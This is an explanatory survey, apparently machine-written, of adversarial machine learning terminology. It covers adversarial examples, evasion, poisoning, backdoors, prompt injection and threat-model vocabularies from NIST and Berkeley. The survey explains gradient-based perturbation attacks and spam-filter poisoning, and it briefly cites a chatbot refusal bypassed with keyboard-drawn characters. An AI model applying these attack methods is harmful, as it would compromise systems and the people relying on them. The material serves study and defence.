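# Terminology and conventions of adversarial attacks on machine learning

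## What an adversarial attack on a machine learning system is

An adversarial attack on a machine learning system is a deliberate way of making the system fail by exploiting how it learned from data. The attacker may alter the inputs the system receives in use, corrupt the data it learns from, or query it to extract private information. In an old example, a spammer pads a message with harmless words to get it past a mail filter. In a newer one, someone places a few stickers on a stop sign so that a vision system misreads it. The study of these attacks and of the defences against them is a large field called adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), count more than 11,000 papers on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

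### A spam filter as an example

A *model* is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A *classifier* is a model that outputs one of a fixed list of labels. A spam filter, for example, labels each message "spam" or "legitimate". During *training*, an algorithm sets the filter's parameters using messages that people have already labelled. In *deployment*, the filter labels messages it was not trained on.

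Many spam filters of the early 2000s were naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple enough to follow by hand. Each word in a message contributes a score, log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)], which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the scores and labels the message spam if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose an advertisement scores 4 points above the threshold. Adding five words that score −1 each brings it below the threshold, and the recipient still reads the same advertisement.

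A *loss function* measures how wrong a model is on a given example. For a spam filter, the loss on a spam message is close to zero when the filter is confident that the message is spam, and large when it is confident that the message is not. The *gradient* of the loss lists the rates at which the loss changes with each quantity it depends on. Let L(w, x, y) be the loss of a filter with parameters w on a message x whose true label is y. Training holds x and y fixed and moves w against the gradient ∇<sub>w</sub>L to lower the loss. An attacker who can inspect the model instead holds w fixed and moves x along ∇<sub>x</sub>L to raise the loss. The calculation used to train a model therefore also shows which small changes to an input raise the loss most. This method applies most directly to images, because pixel values, unlike words, can be changed by small amounts such as a hundredth.

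### "Attack", "attacker" and "adversary"

In research, an *attack* is a method that would make a system fail under stated conditions. Someone who publishes an attack is making a claim about the system and need not believe that anyone has used the method or ever will. Vassilev and colleagues use the word both in this sense and for actual malicious use in a single paragraph. They describe several "evasion attacks" by researchers on commercial malware detectors and an email-protection product, then remark that these did not lead to "attacks in the wild". This is ordinary usage among security engineers, though general readers may find it close to a contradiction.

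The usage comes from computer security, which took it from cryptography. A cryptographer who wants to show that a cipher is safe cannot list everyone who might try to break it, so she defines an *adversary*, an idealised opponent with stated powers (for example, he can read every message but has limited computing time), and asks whether any opponent with those powers could succeed. The people who actually try to break in are *attackers*, the more common word in computer security. The adversary is useful even if he resembles no real person, because a system that withstands him also withstands everyone with lesser powers.

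Machine learning research adopted an adversary of this kind early. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which Kearns and Li first presented in 1988, assumes an adversary who has unlimited computing power, knows what the learning algorithm is supposed to learn, and can see its internal state. Kearns and Li had ordinary sources of error in mind, such as a teacher who is occasionally wrong or a communication line that garbles data in bursts, rather than a real attacker. They assumed malice so that their results would not depend on the errors following a convenient pattern.

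Later authors use "attacker" and "adversary" interchangeably. In the abstract of *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) criticize earlier work for assuming that "the attacker" has perfect knowledge of the classifier. In the introduction, they make the same criticism but write "the adversary". A reader therefore cannot tell from either word whether a real person was behind an attack.

Lowd and Meek concede that working out attacks nobody has carried out may look counterproductive, since it solves spammers' problems for them, but they argue that weaknesses have to be found before anyone can fix them. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) add that a designer who waits for attacks and then patches the system has no protection against new kinds of attack. They want designers to simulate plausible attacks before a system goes into use. This is a good argument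 for studying hypothetical attacks, though it leaves open how many of them deserve a defence.

### From spam filters to neural networks

The field began with real spammers, who had learned to insert innocent words into their messages and to break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. At a spam conference at MIT in January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed that one learning filter could automatically identify which added words would get a message past another. The next month, in the online discussion *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) attributed this weakness to the filters being naive in the literal sense, because they count a good word in a message's favor wherever it appears.

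Later that year Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled the contest as a formal game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier loses by mislabelling messages. Adversary gains if spam gets through, but incurs a cost for every feature changed. For each message that the filter would catch, Adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score under the threshold. Adversary makes those changes only if they cost less than the potential gain, since an advertisement is useless to a spammer if the changes stop it from selling anything. Classifier then adjusts to this strategy. Each player knows all the other's costs and parameters, which Dalvi and colleagues admit is unlikely in practice.

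Lowd and Meek thought this assumption too generous and dropped it. Their adversary does not know the filter's weights, but he can submit messages and see the verdicts. Where a(x) is the cost of using message x, and c(x) = 0 means that the filter passes it, he wants to find

min a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0,

or something close to it, without an absurd number of submissions. For linear classifiers (those that, like naive Bayes, add up weighted features) whose features vary continuously, Lowd and Meek proved that he can come as near to the minimum as he likes, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the features merely record whether a word is present, and every change costs the same, he can get within a factor of two. They called their own set-up an idealisation too, because a real spammer may not know which features the filter measures.

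Linear classifiers had proved vulnerable, and for some years researchers hoped that nonlinear ones would do better. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector of malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Against a nonlinear version, their most aggressive strategy succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files, which they took as a sign that nonlinear classifiers were robust. But they had, in effect, designed the attack for linear classifiers, so its failure against a nonlinear one was weak evidence of robustness. Biggio and his colleagues instead followed the gradient of the classifier's output and evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. Their attack often worked even when they computed the changes on a substitute model trained on different data.

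In the same year Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reached a similar method from another direction. They took an image x that a network f classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]<sup>m</sup>.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, and the last condition keeps each of the m pixel values within its legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was difficult to see. In one figure, the network classified a varied set of altered photographs as ostriches. They named the altered images "adversarial examples".

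Comparing these changes with random noise shows why the discovery made such an impression. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, calculated changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly, so the size of the changes was evidently not what made it fail.

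The field's best-known term, "adversarial example", came from work on interpreting deep networks, not from security research. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what the networks had learned, and expected that a new label would require some visible change to the object or its background. Researchers have since disagreed about what the term covers, including whether the change has to be small.

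Sources also disagree about dates. Biggio and Roli object to histories that begin in 2014, when the paper by Szegedy and colleagues was formally published. Vassilev and colleagues list Kearns and Li's 1988 work among the early known instances of *evasion*, meaning an attack on a finished model through its inputs. But Kearns and Li studied an adversary who controls part of the training data, which is *poisoning* by Vassilev and colleagues' own definitions. In Kearns and Li's model, a learning algorithm asks for examples, and with some fixed probability the adversary chooses the one it receives. They then measure the error of what it has learned on the original, untainted distributions, so nobody tampers with the finished classifier's inputs. The better date for evasion is 2004. Kearns and Li were not the first to study poisoning, since they credit Leslie Valiant with starting the study of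 malicious errors a few years before.

### What the term leaves out

A spam filter that discards a wedding invitation by mistake has failed, but nobody has attacked it. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such accidental flaws from their subject. The distinction depends on how the bad input came about. Accidents and attacks can have the same effect on a model; for example, snow may hide part of a road sign as effectively as a sticker. But a designer can make assumptions about accidents that may not hold for attacks. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) makes the same distinction for training data. Benign noise affects all examples in the same way, for instance by flipping each label independently with a fixed probability below one half, and many efficient algorithms can be modified to learn accurately despite it. Because an adversary chooses which corruptions to introduce,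 a good record against accidents is weak evidence of safety against deliberate attacks, as the handwritten digits also suggest.

Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and this report does the same. They leave other attacks on AI systems, such as stealing the password to the server that runs a filter, to traditional cybersecurity.

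Attacks *on* AI are also distinct from attacks carried out *with* AI. A fraudster who uses a language model to write his letters is attacking the people who receive them, not the model. The categories can overlap. If the developer trained the model to refuse such requests and the fraudster gets around the refusal, he attacks the model as well as the recipients. Graham-Cumming's demonstration also belongs to both categories, because it used one learning filter to attack another.

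The word "adversarial" also has an unrelated use. In a *generative adversarial network*, a technique introduced in 2014, a developer trains two networks against each other. For example, one produces artificial images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, so that both improve. Both networks are part of the developer's own training procedure, so no one is attacking the system. "Adversarial training" is different again, a defence in which the developer adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data.

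### The NIST vocabulary

A shared vocabulary would be useful, since there are so many neighbouring senses and several professions are involved. Even established terms differ between fields. Specialists in traditional cybersecurity say "confidentiality" where those in adversarial machine learning tend to say "privacy". The main attempt to settle usage is the report by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST AI 100-2e2025. Its six authors came from NIST, Northeastern University, the technology company Cisco, and the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security. NIST published it in March 2025, replaced the file with a corrected one in April and noted a further error in June.

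The report has a glossary and classifies attacks. It separates predictive systems, such as a spam filter, from generative ones, such as a chatbot, and sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The main classes for predictive systems are evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy. For generative systems they are poisoning, direct prompting attacks, and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the system will read.

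NIST describes its guidance as voluntary and says that it creates no legal standard. Vassilev and colleagues present their definitions as a starting point and do not claim to be exhaustive. They also decline to say how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on what the system is for. A company can use the NIST terms to describe attacks, but this does not show customers whether its product would survive one.

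## What counts as an adversarial example

The term "adversarial example" has no accepted definition. Goodfellow, who says he coined it for the paper he co-wrote with Szegedy and colleagues, concedes this in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). Two definitions are in common use. The narrow one covers only inputs that the model handled correctly until someone made a small change to them. The broad one covers any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake.

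### The narrow and the broad definition

The narrow definition came first, with the altered images of Szegedy and colleagues. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon after a faint pattern was added. Technical papers still use this definition, including the theoretical paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) extends it to a medical-imaging network that also reports where something lies in the scan, so a wrong location counts as a mistake as well as a wrong label.

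*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) calls a definition of this kind the most intuitive and widely accepted, but points out that the original image is just as close to the altered image as the reverse. Distance alone therefore cannot explain why only the altered image counts as adversarial. The definition also relies on knowing which image came first.

The broad definition comes from *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), an OpenAI blog post by Goodfellow and five colleagues. It covers any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", and does not require the input to be a slightly altered version of an existing one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopted this definition and added that an input counts because an adversary supplied it, not because of any special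 property of the input itself.

Goodfellow wants the standard to be correct behaviour rather than agreement with human perception, because people also fall for optical illusions and he hopes for systems that are harder to fool than a person. He also holds that an adversarial example does not have to fool the model. If only successful examples counted, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, which would make the rate useless for comparing models.

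The "attacker" need not be malicious. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum et al., 2023) describes people who add invisible changes to their own photographs before posting them, so that image generators cannot convincingly edit the images. Technically, the owner is the attacker and the image generator is the victim.

### A wig, a photograph and a phishing page

Vassilev and colleagues report that, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore wigs to get false driving licences past the face recognition of ID.me, an identity-checking service. Under the broad definition, a picture of him in a wig is an adversarial example, because he meant it to deceive the system. Under the narrow definition it is not, because a wig is a large and obvious change. His bare head could count as the original input only if the defender had seen it before the wig went on, as Gilmer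 and colleagues remark about disguises.

An ordinary photograph that a model happens to mislabel fits neither definition, since nobody altered it and nobody intended the mistake. Under the broad definition, though, an unaltered photograph does count if someone chose it to fool the model. Goodfellow once photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a state-of-the-art vision model tagged it only as "material". He counts the picture as an adversarial example because he went out of his way to find a setting that would fool the model. If a shopper had taken the same picture for some other reason, the wrong tag would have been an ordinary error. The broad definition is therefore hard to apply when counting attacks in a log of inputs, because the log seldom records why someone submitted a picture.

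The phishing page comes from a study by Apruzzese and colleagues, which Vassilev and colleagues summarise. A commercial detector had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, and the researchers identified 100 of them as adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. All of these fit the broad definition. The narrow one is hard to apply because cropping changes many pixels, and a researcher who has only the cropped page may not know what the original looked like or whether the detector would have caught it.

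Vassilev and colleagues' glossary defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model, which matches neither of the other definitions. "Modified" implies an original, as in the narrow definition, so the apple, which nobody modified, would not count. But the entry sets no limit on the size of the modification. It requires success, which Goodfellow's definition does not. It also leaves out intention, so read literally, it would include a photograph smudged by a faulty scanner, although Vassilev and colleagues exclude accidents from their subject.

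NIST's main text is closer to the narrow sense. There, an adversarial example is similar to the original, for instance by some measure of distance, and the change is "often" minimal or imperceptible. Because of the word "often", this definition can still include the cropped phishing pages. Authors who cite "the NIST definition" should therefore specify the passage.

### The narrow definition as an optimisation problem

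The narrow definition has one great advantage, which is that it translates directly into mathematics. Gilmer and colleagues give the form that many papers use:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the original input and y is its correct label. L is the loss, with the model's parameters held fixed. The *perturbation* δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size by a chosen measure, and ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest size allowed. The solution is the perturbation within the budget that makes the model most wrong about y. For a neural network, attackers can usually only approximate it.

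The earlier method of Szegedy and colleagues searches for the smallest change that succeeds, which gives a distance for every image. With a fixed budget, the researcher instead takes the worst change found and checks whether the model's answer is now wrong, so the result is a yes or no. This check is necessary because the loss can rise a good deal while the correct label still scores slightly higher than any other.

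The formula also contains an assumption that is easy to miss. The label y belongs to x, but the formula continues to treat it as correct for x + δ. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes three versions of the definition that handle this differently. Write f for the model's answer, c for the true label and x′ for the altered input:

- *Prediction change*: f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the model's answer has changed.
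- *Error region*: f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the model is wrong about the altered input.
- *Corrupted instance*: f(x′) ≠ c(x), so the answer differs from the original's true label.

Suppose a model correctly reads a handwritten 4, and an attacker then adds a stroke that turns it into a real 9. If the model now answers 9, it is correct, so the image is not an adversarial example under the error-region definition, but it is under the other two. If the model still answers 4, it is wrong, and the image is an adversarial example only under the error-region definition. When changes are too small to affect the true label, the three definitions nearly coincide, so most papers can ignore the difference.

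### Measuring the size of a change

Three measures of size are common. For a perturbation with entries δ₁, …, δₙ, one for each pixel of an image, say:

- The *L0* size is the number of entries that are not zero.
- The *L2* size is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- The *L∞* size is the largest change to any single entry, max |δᵢ|.

An L0 budget allows an attacker to change a few pixels to any value, while an L∞ budget allows small changes to every pixel. An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can concentrate them in a few pixels or spread them over many, but larger changes to some pixels leave less for the others.

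A linear classifier shows how much harm a small L∞ change can do. Let it have 10,000 inputs, such as the grey values of a 100 × 100 image on a scale from 0 to 1, and let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01. The classifier multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is positive. A certain image scores +2. The attacker may change each input by at most 0.03, so he lowers by 0.03 every input with a positive weight and raises by 0.03 every input with a negative one:

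δᵢ = −0.03 × sign(wᵢ).

(This ignores pixels already too close to black or white to move that far.) Each change lowers the score by 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, so 10,000 of them lower it by 3, from +2 to −1, and the answer flips to "no". The perturbation has an L∞ size of 0.03, but an L2 size of √(10,000 × 0.03²) = 3 and an L0 size of 10,000.

The attack works because there are so many inputs. With 100 inputs and weights of the same size, the score would have moved by only 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues showed more generally that with n inputs and weights of average size m, the score can move by εmn, which grows with n while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. The direction of each change matters just as much. If the attacker had raised or lowered each of the 10,000 inputs at random, the changes would mostly have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.03 instead of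 3.

The size of the change needed to fool the same classifier is quite different under the other measures. Under L2, the attacker needs a perturbation of size just above 2. Under L0, changing one pixel moves the score by at most 0.01, so the attacker must change more than 200 pixels, or 2% of the image. A budget of 5 is therefore more than enough under L2 but far too small under L0. A value of ε is uninformative without the name of the distance and the scale of the inputs.

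Goodfellow and colleagues carried out this attack on a real linear model, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For neural networks they replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss, which gives the *fast gradient sign method*:

δ = ε × sign(∇<sub>x</sub>L).

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" found that a single step of this kind fooled a wide variety of networks, and concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

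That conclusion is doubtful for deep networks. It assumes that a network is effectively linear in the area around an input, so that the original and altered images lie in the same linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the two images did not lie in the same region, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for linear classifiers, but at best a partial explanation of why deep networks fail.

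### Why the change is supposed to be invisible

The original argument for a small L∞ budget was based as much on the precision of digital images as on human vision. A digital image often stores 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences that small, and for their panda image they used ε = 0.007, equivalent to the smallest bit. But for handwritten digits they used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from blank paper to full ink, which anyone can see. They justified this larger budget by saying that people can still read the digits without difficulty. Readability is a much weaker requirement than invisibility, and researchers have moved between the two ever since.

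Goodfellow later gave a different reason for keeping changes small. Testing a classifier on arbitrary images requires someone to label them correctly, which is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, researchers can reuse the original image's label. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the true label. He calls it a "common misconception" that the aim is to be imperceptible, although the 2013 paper he helped to write describes its perturbations as imperceptible.

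He supports his preference for L∞ with a comparison of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 to every pixel of a 4 leaves it recognisably a 4 but moves it an L2 distance of 4.8. One 4 and one 9 in the same collection are only 2.83 apart, so any L2 budget that permits the noise would also let an attacker turn one digit into another. L∞ gives a sensible order, with the noise at 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits at 0.76. He recommends L∞ mainly for images.

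None of these distances closely matches how people see differences between images. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one by any of these measures. They also reproduce a set of pictures at the same L2 distance from a reference image, some of which look almost the same as it and others plainly different. Although a small enough change is sure to be invisible, a large distance doesn't mean that a person would notice the change. Researchers use these distances because they are easy to compute and reason about.

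*SCOOTER* (2025) instead uses human judgment to define imperceptibility for "unrestricted" adversarial examples, which have no such distance limit and which it says the literature discusses imprecisely. People rate how modified each image looks, and the average rating of the altered images may differ from that of the originals by at most a tolerance Δ, which the paper sets at 0.2. The altered images must therefore look no more suspicious to people than real ones, but each one need not resemble its own original.

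### Five classes of permitted input

Suspicion and resemblance are indeed separate constraints, and Gilmer and colleagues make them part of a classification of what an attacker may submit.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that nobody can tell it from the original | The panda in the laboratory; no compelling case outside it |
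| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything a person would take for a genuine input | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

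A person streaming a boxing match has to transmit that particular match while avoiding an automated system that looks for copies. His viewers want to watch, so they will put up with odd cropping or a film of someone's television as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer has more freedom because he may write any message that delivers the advertisement. He can even draw the message as a picture, in which case there is no original to compare it with.

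Which class applies depends on the setting as well as the model. The banned visitor needs a convincing face only because guards are watching; without them, he could hold up anything that fooled the system. A voice-assistant command hidden in a television advertisement has to sound innocent only if someone is in the room, and hiding it is pointless if the device then reads it aloud. Gilmer and colleagues treat physical limits, such as having to make and wear a mask, as a separate matter that can arise in any class.

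The optimisation problem with its budget ε fits the indistinguishable class best, but only roughly. In the last three classes, there may be no x to which an attacker could add a δ. Gilmer and colleagues start from the lack of a realistic case for the indistinguishable class and make a wider argument about the security value of defences against small changes.

They also tested how well a defence against small changes protects against changes that preserve an image's content. They took the leading defence for handwritten digits, designed to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3, and altered only the background, leaving the digit and a narrow margin around it unchanged. People can still read these images easily, but the defended model withstood none of the attacks. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. Raising ε enough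 to cover such changes would not help, because the permitted range would then also include images of other digits.

### Text and malware

Words, unlike pixels, have no intermediate values. A change to text can be measured by counting the words that changed, which is an L0 distance, but the count doesn't reliably measure how much the meaning changed. Deleting "not" from a sentence changes one word and reverses its meaning, while adding fifty harmless words to a spam message leaves the advertisement intact. Vassilev and colleagues therefore require adversarial text to preserve meaning instead of limiting the size of the change. They cite a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden word but complied when the word was drawn with keyboard characters. They count the difference in meaning between the two requests as zero, although the characters are quite different.

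No formula reliably measures whether an altered input has kept its meaning. Gilmer and colleagues describe the same problem for images, where some of the best available measures of whether two images have similar content are themselves deep neural networks, the same class of systems being tested.

The true label of a malware sample depends on what the program does, so human perception hardly matters. The attacker must keep the program able to run and do its damage. Altering every byte slightly, as one might alter every pixel of an image, would usually break it. But an attacker can rewrite most of a program without affecting its function, and sophisticated malware authors already encrypt the harmful part and vary the routine that decrypts it.

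Similar constraints apply to other security data. Vassilev and colleagues report two studies, covering malicious websites, network traffic and phishing, in which methods from continuous domains such as images produced infeasible examples when applied directly. An infeasible example might be a traffic record whose average packet size exceeds its maximum. Researchers therefore distinguish changes to the numbers that describe a file or connection (feature space) from changes to the file or connection itself (problem space).

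Some papers on malware defence nevertheless keep the narrow definition and allow the attacker to alter only a few of the features the detector measures. Gilmer and colleagues find this implausible because malware authors do not start from a randomly chosen malicious file, and they care about the detector's features only when this helps them evade it.

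## How the attacker's aim, knowledge and access are described

What security engineers call a *threat model* is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, what he knows, what he can change and what limits he works under. Without one, the claim that a spam filter "resists attack" has no definite meaning, because the filter may withstand a stranger who can only send it mail but fail against an employee who can edit its training data.

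Two vocabularies for threat models are in common use. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced one in 2006. The other is NIST's, which Vassilev and colleagues hope will unify earlier schemes. Most of the Berkeley terms have a counterpart in NIST's vocabulary, but some words have changed meaning.

### The Berkeley scheme

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed the older scheme in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* Their running example was an intrusion detection system, which watches a computer network and labels events as normal or as intrusions. They classified attacks on such a system along three axes:

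- *Influence*: A *causative* attack changes what the model learns by influencing its training data. An *exploratory* attack leaves the training alone and looks for weaknesses in the model as it is.
- *Specificity*: A *targeted* attack concerns one particular input or a small set of them. An *indiscriminate* attacker has a looser aim, such as getting any intrusion at all past the system.
- *Security violation*: An *integrity* attack gets something harmful accepted as harmless. An *availability* attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

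This gives eight classes, although specificity is really a matter of degree.

In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) restated the scheme as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm. In an exploratory attack, the attacker then chooses a procedure for producing the inputs on which the trained model f will be judged. In a causative attack, he also chooses a procedure for influencing the training data. The defender's loss is the total cost of the model's answers,

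Σ C(x, f(x), y),

where C is the cost of giving the answer f(x) to an input x whose true label is y. Influence therefore determines which moves the attacker has, while the other two axes determine which errors are expensive. In a targeted integrity attack, for example, the cost falls on a few harmful inputs that the model accepts.

In 2006 the group defined an availability attack as one that causes both false positives and false negatives, but by 2010 the term usually meant an attack that causes harmless inputs to be blocked. A partly overlapping group returned to the earlier wording in another paper called *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011). They also added a third security violation, *privacy*, in which the attacker uses a model's responses to infer confidential information.

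### NIST's stages, goals and capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive systems by stage (training or deployment) and by which of three goals the attacker has. An *availability breakdown* denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. An *integrity violation* makes the system produce predictions that serve the attacker. A *privacy compromise* leaks restricted information about the model or its training data.

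They list six capabilities:

- *Training data control*: inserting or modifying some of the training examples.
- *Model control*: changing the model's parameters.
- *Testing data control*: changing the inputs that the finished model receives.
- *Source code control*: changing the learning algorithm's code, including third-party libraries it relies on.
- *Query access*: submitting inputs and seeing the model's answers.
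- *Label limit*: being unable to choose the labels of the training examples he supplies.

The last of these is a restriction rather than a capability. It matters because people often label training data by hand, so an attacker may be able to add an example but not choose its label.

The two vocabularies correspond roughly as follows.

| Berkeley scheme | NIST class | Main capabilities | Example with a spam filter |
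|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory integrity | Evasion | Testing data control, often query access | A spammer rewords an advertisement until it passes |
| Causative integrity | Targeted or backdoor poisoning | Training data control; for a backdoor, testing data control too | Innocent-looking messages teach the filter to accept a later advertisement |
| Causative availability | Availability poisoning | Training data control | Spam full of ordinary words teaches the filter to block ordinary mail |
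| Exploratory availability | Energy-latency attack | Query access | A flood of pictures, which take longer to analyse than text, delays the mail |
| Privacy (added in 2011) | Privacy attack | Query access | Someone queries the filter to learn whose mail it was trained on |

A *backdoor* is a pattern that the attacker plants in the training data and later adds to an input to trigger the wrong answer. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and testing data.

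The correspondence is imperfect. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* treats poisoning as a causative attack, but NIST's definition of poisoning is broader and includes tampering with a model's parameters or code as well as its data. Few attacks fit the exploratory availability class even when it was introduced. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues illustrated it with a spammer who puts the victim's address in the "From" line, so that bounced messages and angry replies flood the victim's inbox. This attack hardly involves the filter's learning. They suspected that attackers who cannot influence the training have easier ways to disrupt a service.

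NIST also uses "integrity" more broadly than the Berkeley scheme does. If a merchant poisons a competitor's spam filter so that it blocks one customer's order, this is a targeted availability attack in the Berkeley scheme, because a legitimate message is lost. In NIST terms it looks more like targeted poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues classify as an integrity violation. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind on SpamBayes, a popular statistical filter. The attacker sends messages with words he expects the legitimate email to contain. After training on these messages as spam, the filter gives those words higher spam scores and may block the legitimate email. A broader version made the filter useless even though the attacker had access to only 1% of the training messages.

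NIST uses "privacy" in a broader sense than the everyday one. In a *membership inference* attack, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, which may well violate a person's privacy if the records are medical. In *model extraction*, an attacker queries a model to learn about its architecture or parameters. A company that does this to a competitor's model may learn nothing about any individual, but Vassilev and colleagues still class the attack as a privacy compromise. A security engineer would call it a breach of confidentiality. Anyone who reports that a model "resists privacy attacks" should therefore specify whether this means protecting the people in the data, the owner's trade secrets, or both.

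### One email in both vocabularies

Suppose a spammer wants to advertise watches to a mail provider's customers. He opens an account with the provider and sends the advertisement to himself, but the filter moves it to the junk folder. He replaces a few typical spam words with less common synonyms and tries again. After several attempts, a version reaches the inbox, and he sends it to the other customers.

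Barreno and colleagues call this attacker the "shifty spammer" and classify his attack as an exploratory integrity attack. It is exploratory because he does not influence the training, and it is an integrity attack because he gets a harmful message accepted as harmless. His trial messages are *probes*, which use the filter as an oracle that labels whatever he submits. The attack is targeted if he must deliver this particular advertisement, and indiscriminate if he has several campaigns and will send whichever gets through. They also note that he needs a way to see the filter's verdict, that a large number of trial messages may give him away, and that each rewording may make the advertisement less effective.

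In the NIST vocabulary, the attack takes place at deployment and its goal is an integrity violation. The spammer has testing data control, because he writes the messages, and query access, because he sees what the filter does with them. He doesn't know the filter's inner workings, so the attack is black-box. It is also *decision-based*, because he learns only whether a message went to the inbox or to junk. The attack is classed as black-box evasion, and the version of the message that gets through is an adversarial example.

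The classification changes if the filter keeps retraining on incoming mail and the spammer exploits this. He might first send innocent messages that contain the advertisement's words in a different order. A filter that considers words one at a time cannot distinguish these messages from the advertisement, so if it learns that they are legitimate, it will let the advertisement through too. The attack is now causative in the Berkeley scheme and poisoning in NIST's. The spammer now has training data control but faces a label limit, since the provider or its customers decide which messages count as spam. He must also make sure the filter retrains before his campaign begins.

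### What "targeted" refers to

In work on evasion, "targeted" usually means that the attacker chooses which wrong label the model gives. If y is the correct label and t is the attacker's choice, a targeted attack succeeds when f(x′) = t, while an untargeted one succeeds whenever f(x′) ≠ y. If a model has 1,000 labels, an untargeted attack succeeds with any of 999 labels and a targeted attack with only one. The distinction disappears with a spam filter, because a spam message has only one wrong label.

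In the Berkeley scheme, "targeted" refers to the input. An attacker who wants one particular photograph misclassified, under any wrong label, is targeted in the Berkeley sense but untargeted in the evasion sense. A spammer who will send any advertisement that gets through is indiscriminate in the Berkeley sense, even though he wants a specific label.

NIST's "targeted poisoning" is closer to the Berkeley sense. The attacker corrupts training so that the model fails on a few chosen test cases, and may want the model to work normally otherwise so that nobody notices.

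Some authors mix these conventions. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023), a study of how attacks transfer between models, contrasts targeted attacks on a specific set of samples with "untargeted" attacks on generic ones. This is the Berkeley distinction, but the word "untargeted" comes from the evasion literature. A paper that reports a success rate for "targeted attacks" should specify what the attacker chose.

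### White-box, grey-box and black-box

A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the system. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to query it. A *grey-box* attacker is anywhere in between, and might, for example, know a model's architecture but not its parameters.

The boundary between white-box and grey-box is not always clear. Vassilev and colleagues' general definition of white-box includes knowledge of the training data, and their examples of grey-box include an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data. In their chapter on evasion, however, white-box requires only knowledge of the architecture and parameters. This narrower requirement fits the mathematics better, because anyone who has the model can calculate the gradient ∇<sub>x</sub>L without having seen the training data.

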